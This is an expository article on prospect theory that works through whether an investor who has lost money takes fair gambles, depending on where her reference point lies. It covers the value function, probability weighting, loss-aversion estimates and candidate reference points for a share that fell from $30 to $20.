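# Reference points after a loss and risk-seeking by prospect-theory investors

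## Gains, losses and reference points in prospect theory

Prospect theory describes how people choose when outcomes are uncertain, not how they ought to choose. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. Its central idea is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some level of wealth or price, called the reference point, rather than by how rich it leaves them. One use of the theory is to predict whether people who have just lost money will take risks they would otherwise refuse.

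An investor began the year with $1,000 and has lost $100. She can now bet on a coin flip, winning $100 on heads and losing another $100 on tails. Her average gain from the bet is zero. Should a theory of choice predict that she takes the bet or keeps her $900?

Prospect theory predicts that an investor may seek or avoid risk after a loss, depending on her reference point. If she still measures herself against $1,000, she is $100 down, and the theory predicts that she will take the coin flip. If her reference point has moved to $900, the flip is a chance to win or lose $100, and the theory predicts that she will refuse it. The risk-seeking therefore comes from a reference point that lags behind the fall in wealth, as Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979.

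### Fair gambles and how they differ

The flip is a fair gamble, meaning that its expected gain in money is zero. The expected gain is the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability, here ½ × $100 + ½ × (−$100) = 0. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in 1738, Bernoulli (1954) wrote that mathematicians generally agreed on this rule.

Fair gambles can differ in how widely their outcomes spread. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. A coin flip to win or lose $100 has a variance of 10,000, and a flip to win or lose $200 has a variance of 40,000.

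A mean-preserving spread makes outcomes more dispersed without changing their average. Doubling the stakes of the flip does this, as does adding a second flip, for $50, to the winning side of the first. With the second flip, the outcomes are $150 and $50, with a probability of ¼ each, and −$100, with a probability of ½. The average is still zero, but the variance rises to 11,250. Stopping also counts as a gamble, with a single outcome and no variance, so an investor who takes a fair flip has chosen a mean-preserving spread of her current wealth.

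Skewness measures how lopsided a gamble is. Suppose a player flips two coins, winning $300 if both land heads and losing $100 otherwise. The gamble is fair, since ¼ × $300 equals ¾ × $100, and its variance is 30,000. Reversing the signs, so that two heads lose $300 and any other result wins $100, leaves the mean and variance unchanged. But the first gamble resembles buying a lottery ticket, while the second resembles selling insurance. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). It is +1.15 for the first gamble, −1.15 for the second and zero for a single even-money coin flip.

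A gamble can have a larger variance than another without being a mean-preserving spread of it. The flip for $200 has a larger variance than the insurance-like gamble, but it is not a mean-preserving spread of that gamble because its worst outcome is less bad. The difference matters for expected utility theory, which economists used before prospect theory and mostly still use.

### Expected utility over wealth

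Bernoulli wanted to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the following game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul 2ⁿ ducats if the first head comes on toss n. The expected payment is infinite, because each possible length of the game adds one ducat to it. According to O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Bernoulli's answer was that people care about the expected utility of money and that each further ducat adds less utility than the one before.

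In its modern form the theory takes a person with wealth w, adds each possible gain or loss x to that wealth, and averages the utility of the totals:

U = Σ p · u(w + x)

When extra money adds less and less utility, the function u is concave, so a straight line between any two points on its graph runs below the curve. The expected utility of a fair flip is the midpoint of such a line, which is lower than the utility of not flipping. If u is the square root of wealth, an investor who stops at $900 has a utility of 30. Flipping for $100 gives her the average of √1,000 and √800, which is 29.95, so she refuses. She would also have refused at the start of the year, when she had $1,000, because flipping would have given her an expected utility of 31.58, compared with 31.62 for keeping her money.

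With any strictly concave u, not just the square root, she rejects every fair gamble at every level of wealth, and more generally any mean-preserving spread of what she has. In the formula, the loss only lowers w, so it can change how strongly she dislikes the flip, but she will still dislike it. If people become less averse to risk as they grow richer, as economists often believe, then losing $100 makes her slightly more cautious.

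One way to explain the investor's choice is to drop the assumption that u is concave. O'Donoghue and Sprenger point out that expected utility theory allows u any shape, and in 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed a curve with both concave and convex stretches to explain why the same people buy lottery tickets and insurance. A convex stretch around $900 would make our investor accept. But expected utility over wealth does not depend on how a person reached their current wealth, so the same stretch would also make anyone else with $900 and the same u accept, including someone who started the year with $800 and has been winning.

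Harry Markowitz suggested in 1952 that people assign utility to gains and losses relative to their present wealth. He also allowed that this reference point might shift after a recent windfall gain or loss, an early version of the issue raised by the investor's coin flip.

Small stakes also pose a problem for expected-utility theory. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximizer turns down an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance to lose $1,000 or gain any sum. Refusing the small bet seems ordinary, but it would be strange to refuse the large one if the possible gain were a billion dollars. The curvature of u over wealth therefore explains everyday caution poorly.

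### Counting from a reference point

Prospect theory replaces u with a value function v, which assigns a subjective value to each gain or loss. If x is now an outcome and r the reference point in the same units, then, leaving probability weighting aside for the moment, a gamble is worth

V = Σ p · v(x − r)

This is still an expectation, and people who work with prospect theory often call it "expected utility". For a prospect-theory investor, the phrase means the expectation of v, not of a utility over total wealth.

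Two questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiments, which O'Donoghue and Sprenger reproduce, show why prospect theory measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point rather than as final wealth. In the first, people imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the second, they imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In terms of final wealth, both questions offer a choice between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the certain sum in the first question and the gamble in the second.

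Respondents seem to have ignored the opening gift and measured gains and losses from a level of wealth that already included it. A reference point can evidently adjust to a change in wealth at once, at least when the change is only described in a questionnaire. Their answers do not show whether it adjusts as easily after a real loss.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function a specific form, with x now standing for the gain or loss itself:

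v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

with α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Each parameter stands for one property of the theory.

The parameter λ measures loss aversion, or how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. A gain of $100 has a value of 100^0.88, or 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or −129.5. For the investor whose reference point has dropped to $900, stopping is worth zero and the flip is worth the average of 57.5 and −129.5, which is −36, so she refuses it. She would need a prize of about $251 to risk $100, so she also turns down Rabin's $110 bet, but her refusal does not imply the absurd consequence for large bets.

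Diminishing sensitivity means that each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before, which makes v concave for gains and convex for losses. The parameter α measures this effect, and sensitivity fades faster the further α is below 1. The first $100 of loss reduces value by 129.5 units and the second $100 by only 108.8. Suppose now that the investor's reference point has stayed at $1,000. Stopping leaves her with a loss of $100, worth −129.5. The flip leaves her with either no loss or a loss of $200, for an average value of ½ × (−238.3) = −119.1, so she accepts it.

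That second answer comes entirely from the curve's convexity over losses. Loss aversion doesn't affect it, because both options lie at or below the reference point, so λ multiplies both and drops out of the comparison. With an exponent of 0.88 the convexity is slight, and the flip is as good to her as a certain loss of $91, only $9 better than stopping. In *What Drives the Disposition Effect?*, a study of why investors sell their winning stocks more readily than their losing ones, Barberis and Xiong (2006) call the 1992 curve "only mildly convex over losses", and much of their analysis depends on how mild that convexity is.

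### Probability weighting

Finally, people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, and above all give small ones too much weight. In the 1992 experiment, the median participant valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, though its expected gain is $5, and treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a certain loss of $8. These valuations are consistent with buying lottery tickets and insurance, respectively.

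Tversky and Kahneman replaced each probability p of a single gain with a decision weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and used the same formula, with its own exponent, for losses. Their median exponents were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain then counts as about 13%. When a gamble has several gains or several losses, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount. This prevents the theory from predicting that someone will choose a gamble plainly worse than another on offer.

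The weights and the curvature of v together produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely, but they do the opposite when the probabilities are small. Twenty-two of the 25 participants showed the whole pattern.

Probability weighting matters less for an even coin flip. A probability of one half gets a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, and these weights don't change the investor's two choices. With a reference point of $900, the investor stops, because the flip is worth −34.6 and stopping is worth zero. With a reference point of $1,000, the investor takes the flip, which is worth −108.2, against −129.5 for stopping. Barberis and Xiong leave weighting out of their model on the grounds that it mainly affects skewed gambles and most stocks are not highly skewed. The omission would be serious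 for a lottery-like gamble.

### How firm the parameters are

The values 0.88 and 2.25 have stayed in use longer than their origin in a small experiment would suggest. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, had each make a long series of choices in three one-hour sessions, and paid each a flat $25 regardless of their choices. The published numbers are medians of the parameters fitted to each student. In separate questions about even-chance bets, the median student required a possible gain of $61 to risk $25 and $202 to risk $100. A set of medians need not reproduce any student's answers, and the two parameters together imply a required gain of $251 for the second bet, which is more than the $202 observed.

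Later measurements of loss aversion run a little lower. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. In an earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), they reported a median of only 1.69, which is below the mean because a few very high estimates pull the mean up. They also warned that when gains and losses have different exponents, λ has no fixed meaning because its size changes with the unit of money, a problem that a common α avoids.

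An investor whose reference point has fully adapted refuses the even flip if λ is above 1, whatever its exact value, and accepts it if λ is below 1. The second case may be common. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys of representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, with real money at stake. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles that would lose them money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found 70 to 90% of participants loss averse. In the new surveys, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain part of the difference. A loss-tolerant investor takes the fair flip even when her reference point has fallen all the way to $900, so adapting to the loss does not make her cautious.

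The exponent matters more to the investor who has not adapted, and estimates of it have also changed. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) drew on 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, and its averages correspond to an exponent of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. At 0.71, the flip from $100 below the reference point is as good as a certain loss of $75, so its advantage over stopping is $25, compared with $9 at the 1992 value. Estimates vary widely between studies, though, and Imai and colleagues could not explain about half of that variation even after accounting for many features of each study's design. The best predictor they found was how the experimenters elicited choices, which should make no difference in prospect theory.

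## Calculating whether a fair gamble is worth taking after a loss

In "Shifts of Reference", a short passage of their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky explained how a past loss can change a choice. They imagined a businessman who has lost 2,000 and must now choose between a certain gain of 1,000 and an even chance of gaining 2,000 or nothing. If he has adapted to the loss, he treats this as a choice between gains, but if he hasn't, he compares a certain loss of 1,000 with an even chance of losing 2,000 or breaking even.

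If we ignore probability weighting for now, the 1992 value function predicts a different choice in each case. For the adapted businessman, the certain gain has a value of 437 and the gamble 402, so he takes the money. If he still counts from his old wealth, the certain loss has a value of −982 and the gamble −904, so he gambles, even though both options pay 1,000 on average and the gamble has more variance.

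### The 1979 proposition and its proof

Kahneman and Tversky then proved that incomplete adaptation to a loss can increase risk-seeking. They started with a person who is indifferent between taking and leaving a gamble that wins x with probability p and otherwise loses y. If he has first lost z, an amount smaller than x, and his reference point has not moved, he strictly prefers the gamble to stopping.

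In the proof, π(p) is the decision weight that he gives to probability p.

1. Because the gamble was just acceptable before the loss, π(p)v(x) + π(1−p)v(−y) = 0.
2. After the loss, the gamble is worth π(p)v(x−z) + π(1−p)v(−y−z), and stopping is worth v(−z).
3. Since v is concave for gains, v(x−z) > v(x) − v(z). Since v is convex for losses, v(−y−z) > v(−y) + v(−z).
4. Putting these into step 2, the gamble is worth more than π(p)v(x) + π(1−p)v(−y) − π(p)v(z) + π(1−p)v(−z). The first two terms add up to zero, by step 1.
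5. Loss aversion means that −v(z) > v(−z), so what remains is greater than [π(p) + π(1−p)]v(−z).
6. The two weights add up to less than 1, a property that Kahneman and Tversky called subcertainty. Since v(−z) is negative, multiplying it by less than 1 brings it closer to zero, so the gamble is worth more than v(−z).

The result depends mainly on step 3. Reducing a large gain by z hurts less than losing z separately, because the last dollars of a gain matter least. Adding z to an existing loss also hurts less than losing z alone. Without probability weighting, the weights add up to exactly 1 and step 6 becomes an equality, but the result still follows from the strict inequalities before it.

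The proposition does not cover fair gambles, though, because a gamble must make money on average to be just acceptable to a loss-averse person. The earlier flip for $251 against $100 is an example. After an unadapted loss of $100, that gamble is worth −77.7, against −129.5 for stopping, so the person is eager to take it. But its expected gain is about $75, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take it too. A fair flip for $100 was worth −36 before the loss, so it was not acceptable then, and step 1 of the proof fails.

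### Why convexity is enough below the reference point

Fair gambles need a separate argument, from Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average:

E[v(X)] ≥ v(E[X])

Suppose an investor has an unadapted loss of k and faces a fair gamble that can at best bring her back to the reference point. Every possible outcome X is then zero or a loss, and v is convex over that range. Because the gamble is fair, the average of X is −k. By Jensen's inequality, the average of v(X) is therefore at least v(−k), which is what she gets by stopping. If α is below 1, the gamble is strictly better than stopping.

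This argument holds for any odds and any number of outcomes, and λ cancels as before. But if even one outcome lies above the reference point, the gamble spans the kink in v, where v is not convex, so whether she accepts depends on the specific numbers.

### A share that has fallen from $30 to $20

In *Reference Point Adaptation*, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006) gave an example of a share bought at $30 that has dropped to $20 and is equally likely to rise or fall by $5 next. They argued that an investor whose reference point is still $30 will hold the share, while one whose reference point has moved to $20 will sell it.

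With the reference point at $30, selling gives her a certain loss of $10, worth −2.25 × 10^0.88 = −17.07. Holding gives her an equal chance of losing $5 or $15. Since 5^0.88 is 4.12 and 15^0.88 is 10.84, holding is worth −2.25 × ½ × (4.12 + 10.84) = −16.83. Holding is worth more, so she holds, as Arkes and colleagues said. With the reference point at $20, selling is worth zero and holding is worth ½ × 4.12 − ½ × 2.25 × 4.12 = −2.58, so she sells.

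Replacing $5 with other price moves gives the following values.

| Move up or down | Outcomes counted from $30 | Value of holding, reference point $30 | Value of holding, reference point $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (she sells) | −10 | −17.07 | 0 |
| $5 | −5 or −15 | −16.83 | −2.58 |
| $10 | 0 or −20 | −15.71 | −4.74 |
| $15 | +5 or −25 | −17.05 | −6.77 |
| $16 | +6 or −26 | −17.37 | −7.17 |

If her reference point is $20, the share becomes less attractive to her as the size of its possible move increases. With a reference point of $30, her purchase price, it becomes more attractive until the possible move reaches about $10, when a gain would return the share to that price. Larger moves make it less attractive, and if the possible move is $16, she would rather sell.

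The advantages are worth little money. The $5 move is as good to her as a certain loss of $9.84, so she would sell for 16 cents more than the market price. For the $10 move, she would want about 90 cents more. Real choices are inconsistent enough to hide differences of that size. When Tversky and Kahneman had students value six gambles again in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

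### The largest stake she will accept

The table can be turned into a rule for any loss. Let k be the unadapted loss and s the stake of a fair coin flip. Up to s = k, Jensen's inequality settles the matter and she accepts. Beyond that, the flip leaves her with a gain of s − k or a loss of s + k, and she accepts if

½(s − k)^α − ½λ(s + k)^α ≥ −λk^α

Multiplying by 2 and rearranging gives

(s − k)^α ≥ λ[(s + k)^α − 2k^α]

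Doubling both s and k multiplies each side by 2^α, so the decision depends only on the ratio of s to k. With α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, the two sides are equal when s is 1.505 times k. An investor who is $10 down accepts a fair flip for up to $15.05, and one who is $1,000 down accepts up to $1,505. Tversky and Kahneman found that this kind of scaling held approximately in their data for stakes of up to a few hundred dollars.

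The most attractive stake is where another dollar of possible gain is worth exactly as much as another dollar of possible loss. Setting the two slopes equal gives

(s + k)/(s − k) = λ^(1/(1−α))

The right-hand side is about 861, so the best stake is 1.002k, or $10.02 for the investor who is $10 down. Experimenters later looked for a break-even effect, a special attraction to gambles that could win back the loss. This effect follows from the shape of the value function, without also assuming that investors want to get even.

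Partial adaptation makes k smaller. Suppose the share has fallen to $20 and the investor's reference point has followed it down to $26. Her unadapted loss is $6 and her limit is about $9, so she accepts a $5 move but refuses a $10 move. She keeps accepting the $5 move until her reference point falls to about $23.30. It has then moved two-thirds of the way to the share price, which is enough to make her sell. Arkes and colleagues found in questionnaires that reference points moved part of the way after a loss.

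With the 1992 weights for an even chance, probability weighting raises the limit from 1.5k to just under 2k. This is because each outcome of the flip counts for less than its probability (the two weights add up to only 0.87), while the certain loss from stopping counts in full.

### What each parameter contributes

Without diminishing sensitivity, a lagging reference point and loss aversion can make the investor indifferent to a fair gamble, but they can't make her prefer it. When α = 1, each dollar of loss hurts as much as the last, so any fair flip up to the break-even stake is worth exactly −λk, the same as stopping. For larger stakes, the flip is worth ½(λ − 1)(s − k) less than stopping, so a loss-averse investor refuses.

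Without loss aversion, the upper limit disappears. When λ = 1, the difference between (s + k)^α and (s − k)^α is at most 2^α × k^α, which is less than 2k^α, so the inequality above holds for every stake. She also likes the flip more as the stake grows. When the stake is very large, the possible gain and the possible loss are almost equally far from the reference point, so their values nearly cancel out and the original loss of k has little effect.

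The largest acceptable stake, in multiples of k, depends heavily on both parameters:

| Loss aversion λ | α = 0.88 | α = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 1.955 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.6 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 1.31 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

An exponent of 0.70 is close to the averages that Imai and colleagues found for gains and losses. Combined with Brown and colleagues' mean λ of 1.955, it gives a limit of about four times the loss and raises the most attractive stake from k to 1.24k. These figures are rough, because researchers estimate λ together with an exponent and the two meta-analyses covered different studies. Still, they show that the 1.5k limit is specific to the 1992 parameters. The $20 share can't fall by more than $20, or 2k, so with the newer numbers the investor accepts every possible even-chance move.

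### The dispute over loss aversion

The table includes lower values of λ because studies disagree about its size. *A Parametric Analysis of Prospect Theory's Functionals for the General Population* (2009) reported a λ of 1.6 and a value function convex for losses, from an experiment on a representative sample of 1,935 people. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). The ratio also varied with the stakes among Tversky and Kahneman's own students, whose median required prize fell from 2.44 times the loss for a possible loss of $25 to 1.87 times for one of $150.

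Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, argued that whether people accept a fair gamble depends on how experimenters put the question. They offered students an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agoras, about $2.70, for real money. When asked whether they wanted to play, 32% said yes, but 49% chose the gamble when the alternative was described as a certain zero. Other students saw the same stake written as 10 sheqels, and about half of them accepted under either wording.

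The students might have felt that they were playing with the experimenters' money, since a fee for turning up covered any loss. Ert and Erev therefore recruited 72 students for two experiments. One was unrelated and paid them for their effort. In the other, they chose between a bet with an even chance of winning or losing 10 sheqels and the same bet for 20. The larger bet is a mean-preserving spread of the smaller, and anyone with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) above 1 should avoid it, but 58% chose it. Loss aversion did appear in another of their experiments when the stakes were high.

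For fair flips up to the break-even stake, λ affects the prediction only for an investor who has adapted to her loss. If about half of people accept a small fair flip when they have lost nothing, an investor's accepting one after a loss is weak evidence that her reference point has lagged. A test has to compare her choice with those of similar people who haven't lost, or with her own earlier choices.

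Students turned the gamble down under Ert and Erev's first wording, which made the safe option the status quo. For a shareholder, the status quo is keeping the gamble she already owns. If people prefer the status quo for its own sake, even an investor who has adapted to her loss might keep the share, though Ert and Erev did not test that case.

### Gambles with unequal odds

Suppose the investor can choose a gamble that has a chance p of winning back exactly k and otherwise costs her more. For the gamble to be fair, the further loss must be pk/(1−p), which brings her total loss to k/(1−p). Its value is

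−(1−p) × λ[k/(1−p)]^α = −λk^α(1−p)^(1−α)

The first part, −λk^α, is the value of stopping. The last part is a fraction that shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1, so she likes the gamble more the likelier it is to let her break even, however large the other possible loss. With k = $10, a one-in-322 chance of being about $3,200 down, and otherwise breaking even, feels half as bad to her as a certain $10 loss. A gambler who keeps doubling her stake until she is even creates a gamble of this form.

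This is because the value function is convex for losses of any size, so it keeps flattening as they grow. Making the worst outcome ten times larger makes it only 7.6 times as painful, but keeping the gamble fair requires cutting that outcome's probability to a tenth.

Li, Liu and Shui (2024) find the same taste in *Risk Seeking*, where an investor below her reference point can buy or sell short any amount of a stock whose price follows the usual lognormal distribution. (Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, which profits if the price falls.) She always takes a large position in one direction or the other, because a moderate one would probably leave her still behind. By their formula, she sells the stock short if its expected return only matches the interest rate. A lognormal price has a few very large rises but ends below its average more often than above it, so a short seller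 usually wins a little and occasionally loses a great deal.

Probability weighting can reverse this preference because it gives extra weight to those rare disasters. The next table applies the 1992 weighting function for losses to the investor who is $10 down and values stopping at −17.07.

| Chance of breaking even | Further loss otherwise | Value without weighting | Value with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
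| 50% | $10 | −15.71 | −14.26 |
| 75% | $30 | −14.45 | −16.97 |
| 90% | $90 | −12.95 | −22.03 |
| 99% | $990 | −9.82 | −38.96 |
| 99.9% | $9,990 | −7.45 | −62.70 |

With probability weighting, she accepts the gamble only when the bad outcome has a probability of about one in four or more. The median answers that Tversky and Kahneman collected fit this pattern. Students rated an even chance of losing $200 as bad as a certain loss of $89, and a 25% chance of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $23.50. They therefore preferred both gambles to losing the expected amounts, $100 and $25, for certain. At lower probabilities the preference reversed. A 10% chance of losing $200 was as bad as a certain loss of $23, which is more than the expected loss of $20, and a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as a certain loss of $14, more than three times the expected loss of $4. The students had lost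 nothing beforehand, and the losses were imaginary.

The reversal depends on the difference between two exponents. For a tiny probability q of disaster, the weight is close to q^0.69, and the pain of the corresponding fair loss grows like q^−0.88. Their product grows as q shrinks only because 0.69 is smaller than 0.88. Imai and colleagues' averages are almost equal, at 0.68 for a similar measure of sensitivity to probability and about 0.71 for the loss exponent. Tversky and Kahneman also claimed accuracy for their weighting formula only between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations.

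Weighting also makes long shots attractive. Suppose the fallen share has a 10% chance of gaining $30 and a 90% chance of losing another $3.33. If she counts from $30, she values this gamble at −18.39 without weighting, which is worse than selling, and at −14.44 with weighting, which is better. Even after she has fully adapted and counts from $20, some longer shots appeal to her. For example, she values a fair gamble with a 1% chance of winning $990 and a 99% chance of losing $10 at about +7.8. Buying lottery-like stocks after a loss is therefore poor evidence that she still feels the loss.

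### When the best gamble does not exist

In these examples, the investor can choose the shape of her gamble, so there may be no best choice under the theory. Jin and Zhou (2013), in *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time*, call a maximization problem well-posed if the value that can be reached has a finite upper limit, and ill-posed otherwise. They take an ill-posed problem as a sign that the trade-off is set up wrongly.

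Gambles that aim to break even can be worth at most zero to the investor, but she can aim higher. Still $10 down, she could take a fair gamble that puts her $100 ahead with probability 0.9999 and otherwise leaves her about $1.1 million behind. Without probability weighting, this gamble is worth +10.9 to her, which is better than never having lost the $10. By making the large loss even less likely while keeping the gamble fair, she can bring its value as close as she likes to that of a certain $100 gain. She can then do the same with a target of $1,000. Jin and Zhou proved that this works generally when the value of gains has no upper limit, investors do not weight the probabilities of losses, and the market sells protection against ever more expensive bad states. Their investor borrows heavily to buy a claim that pays in good states, and accepts a huge loss in a very unlikely bad state.

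An investor may accept a fair gamble even without a past loss. If she measures gains and losses from her current wealth and λ is above 1, she refuses every fair coin flip, but she accepts a fair gamble with uneven odds once her odds of winning exceed λ^(1/(1−α)). This threshold is 861 to 1, the same number that determined the best stake earlier, and above it she wants the stake to be as large as possible. With λ = 1.955 and α = 0.70, the threshold is only about 9.3 to 1.

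*Portfolio Choice under Loss Aversion* (Li, Liu and Shui, 2024) found the same dependence on skewness in a more general setting. The more skewed the available assets are, in either direction, the larger λ must be to keep the best position finite. For a fair gamble with two outcomes, λ must exceed the odds raised to the power 1 − α. With α = 0.88, this threshold is 1 at even odds, 1.74 at 99 to 1 and 2.29 at 999 to 1, which is slightly above the 1992 estimate of λ. A λ above 1 is therefore necessary but may not be enough. *Portfolio choice under cumulative prospect theory* (He and Zhou, 2011) identified aversion to large losses as the critical quantity, and an experiment with bets of a few dollars does not measure it.

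Adding probability weights improves the calculation for losses but can make it worse for gains. Jin and Zhou constructed a claim with a finite price and an infinite value to an investor who overweights small chances of winning. The 1992 function has the same weakness. An adapted investor would pay $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000, even though the average payout is 50 cents, because she values the prize at +22.6 and the price at −17.1. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) proved in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* that, under nearly every version of the functions in use, a firm could design gambles that take unlimited expected profit from such customers. No firm does this, so the functions must be wrong for some extreme gambles.

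These problems don't arise when the investor chooses between selling and one particular flip, because she can't change the stake or the odds. When she can change them, economists usually add a limit. In their paper on loss aversion, Li and colleagues list bans on short selling, a rule that wealth can't fall below zero, a maximum tolerable loss, and value functions that turn concave again when wealth is very low.

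The predicted gamble then depends largely on the limit on losses. If the investor with the $20 share can lose all $20 but no more, and does not weight probabilities, her best fair gamble is, to within a few cents, a two-thirds chance of getting back to $30 and a one-third chance of ending with nothing. If her broker won't let her fall below $10, it is an even chance of winning or losing $10.

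## Choosing a reference point and measuring how far it moves

Kahneman and Tversky usually took a person's current position as the reference point, but they said an expectation or an aspiration could serve instead. They gave no rule for choosing among these or for updating the reference point over time. Predicting an investor's choice requires both rules, because whether the investor holds or sells a share that has fallen from $30 to $20 depends on the reference point.

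### Candidates for the fallen share

Most studies of investors use the purchase price as the reference point. The investor decided to buy at that price, and it determines whether the purchase has made money. An investor who buys more than once can have several purchase prices. If she bought one share at $30 and a second at $22 as the price fell, her average purchase price is $26. Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, note that researchers mostly use the average, and more rarely the first or latest purchase price.

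For a business project, the equivalent reference point is the total money spent on it. An owner who has spent $30,000 on a café that would now sell for $20,000 may measure her gains and losses from $30,000, and every further payment raises the total she wants to recover.

Other possible reference points don't depend on what she paid. If the share rose to $36 before it fell, she may measure gains and losses from that peak, since she could have sold there. She may also have set a goal, such as selling at $33. Heath, Larrick and Wu argued in 1999 that goals work as reference points. According to *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?* (Lee, Kräussl and colleagues, 2010), their results suggest that people take more risks while they are still short of a goal. If she measures from her current wealth, past prices don't matter.

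The table applies the earlier limit of about 1.5 times the unadapted loss to each of these.

| Reference point | Price | Unadapted loss per share | Largest fair flip she accepts | If the share can move by $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past peak | $36 | $16 | $24.08 | Holds |
| Goal | $33 | $13 | $19.57 | Holds |
| First purchase price, or money sunk in that share | $30 | $10 | $15.05 | Holds |
| Average purchase price | $26 | $6 | $9.03 | Holds |
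| Latest purchase price | $22 | $2 | $3.01 | Sells |
| Current price | $20 | $0 | None | Sells |

Four of the six reference points lead the investor to hold the share, so an observer who sees her hold learns little about which one she uses. The observer would learn more if the price could move further, because with a possible move of $16 she would sell if her reference point were $30 but hold if it were $33 or $36.

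Candidate reference points are even harder to tell apart in trading records, because they tend to rise and fall together. Baucells and colleagues give the example of testing whether investors measure gains and losses from the highest past price or from the average. A share sold at its peak is also above its average, and one sold below its average is also below its peak, so only sales between the two prices can show which one investors use. That rules out about half of an ordinary set of transactions.

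### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin suggested in 2006 that people measure gains and losses from what they recently expected. Their 2007 paper, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, defined the reference point as the rational expectations a person held about an outcome between first focusing on it and shortly before it occurred. Expectations are rational if they match the true probabilities, including the probabilities of the person's own later choices. An employee who expected a salary of $100,000 and receives $90,000 counts this as a loss, however little she had before.

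For amounts small enough that each dollar is about equally useful, the value of ending with wealth w is

u(w) = w + Σ q · μ(w − r)

where q is the probability that she gave to each level of wealth r, and μ treats gains and losses as the value function does. The reference point can therefore be a whole distribution. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and gets $50 feels both a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100.

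Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person who can pay $55 to insure against a 50% chance of having to pay $100. Suppose a dollar of loss counts twice as much as a dollar of gain, with no diminishing sensitivity. If she expected to pay nothing, insuring is worth −55 − 2 × 55 = −165. Taking the risk is worth −50 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −150, so she takes it.

If she had planned to buy the insurance, the $55 no longer feels like a loss, and insuring is worth −55. Going without would leave her either $55 better off or $45 worse off than she expected, which is worth −50 + ½ × 55 − ½ × 2 × 45 = −67.5, so she insures. If she had planned to go uninsured, going without is worth −75 and insuring −87.5, so she follows that plan too, and both expectations are self-fulfilling. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person picks the best of the plans she knows she will carry out, which here is to insure.

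For the fallen share, the prediction depends on how sure the investor was of her $30. If she was certain of it, she holds, as before. If she expected an even chance of $20 or $40, holding is worth −16.94 and selling −15.71 under the 1992 value function, so she sells. Both values omit the term w, which is the same for either choice. Her average expectation is $30 in both cases, but in the second she also compares outcomes with $20, and holding risks a $5 loss relative to that price.

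Kőszegi and Rabin draw the same conclusion about owners of houses and stocks. Owners who expected to make money will take risks when they unexpectedly lose it, while someone who bought a very risky stock knowing there was a good chance of losing will be less eager to break even. Some trading data fit this. Chiyachantana and Yang (2010), in *Reference Point Adaptation and Disposition Effect*, found that large institutions sold losing positions more readily after recent bad news, and when the stock was highly speculative. But bad news also lowers an investor's forecast of the price, which is a reason to sell whatever her reference point is.

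### Anchoring, sunk costs and the disposition effect

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring, the tendency to estimate a number by starting from an initial value and adjusting too little. A purchase price of $30 can act as an anchor by fixing the reference point, so that a price of $20 feels like a loss, or by distorting a forecast, so that the investor thinks the share is really worth about $30 and will probably rise.

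A distorted forecast can make her hold even if her reference point has fallen to $20. She then holds the share with the $5 move if she believes its chance of rising is above λ/(1 + λ), or 69% with the 1992 parameters. Such beliefs do change with losses. In an experiment with 111 students at a Dutch university, Lee and colleagues found that participants expected the price to keep falling after a recent drop but to bounce back as their total loss grew. To isolate the reference point, an experimenter must therefore control beliefs about the next price, for example by letting a coin toss decide it.

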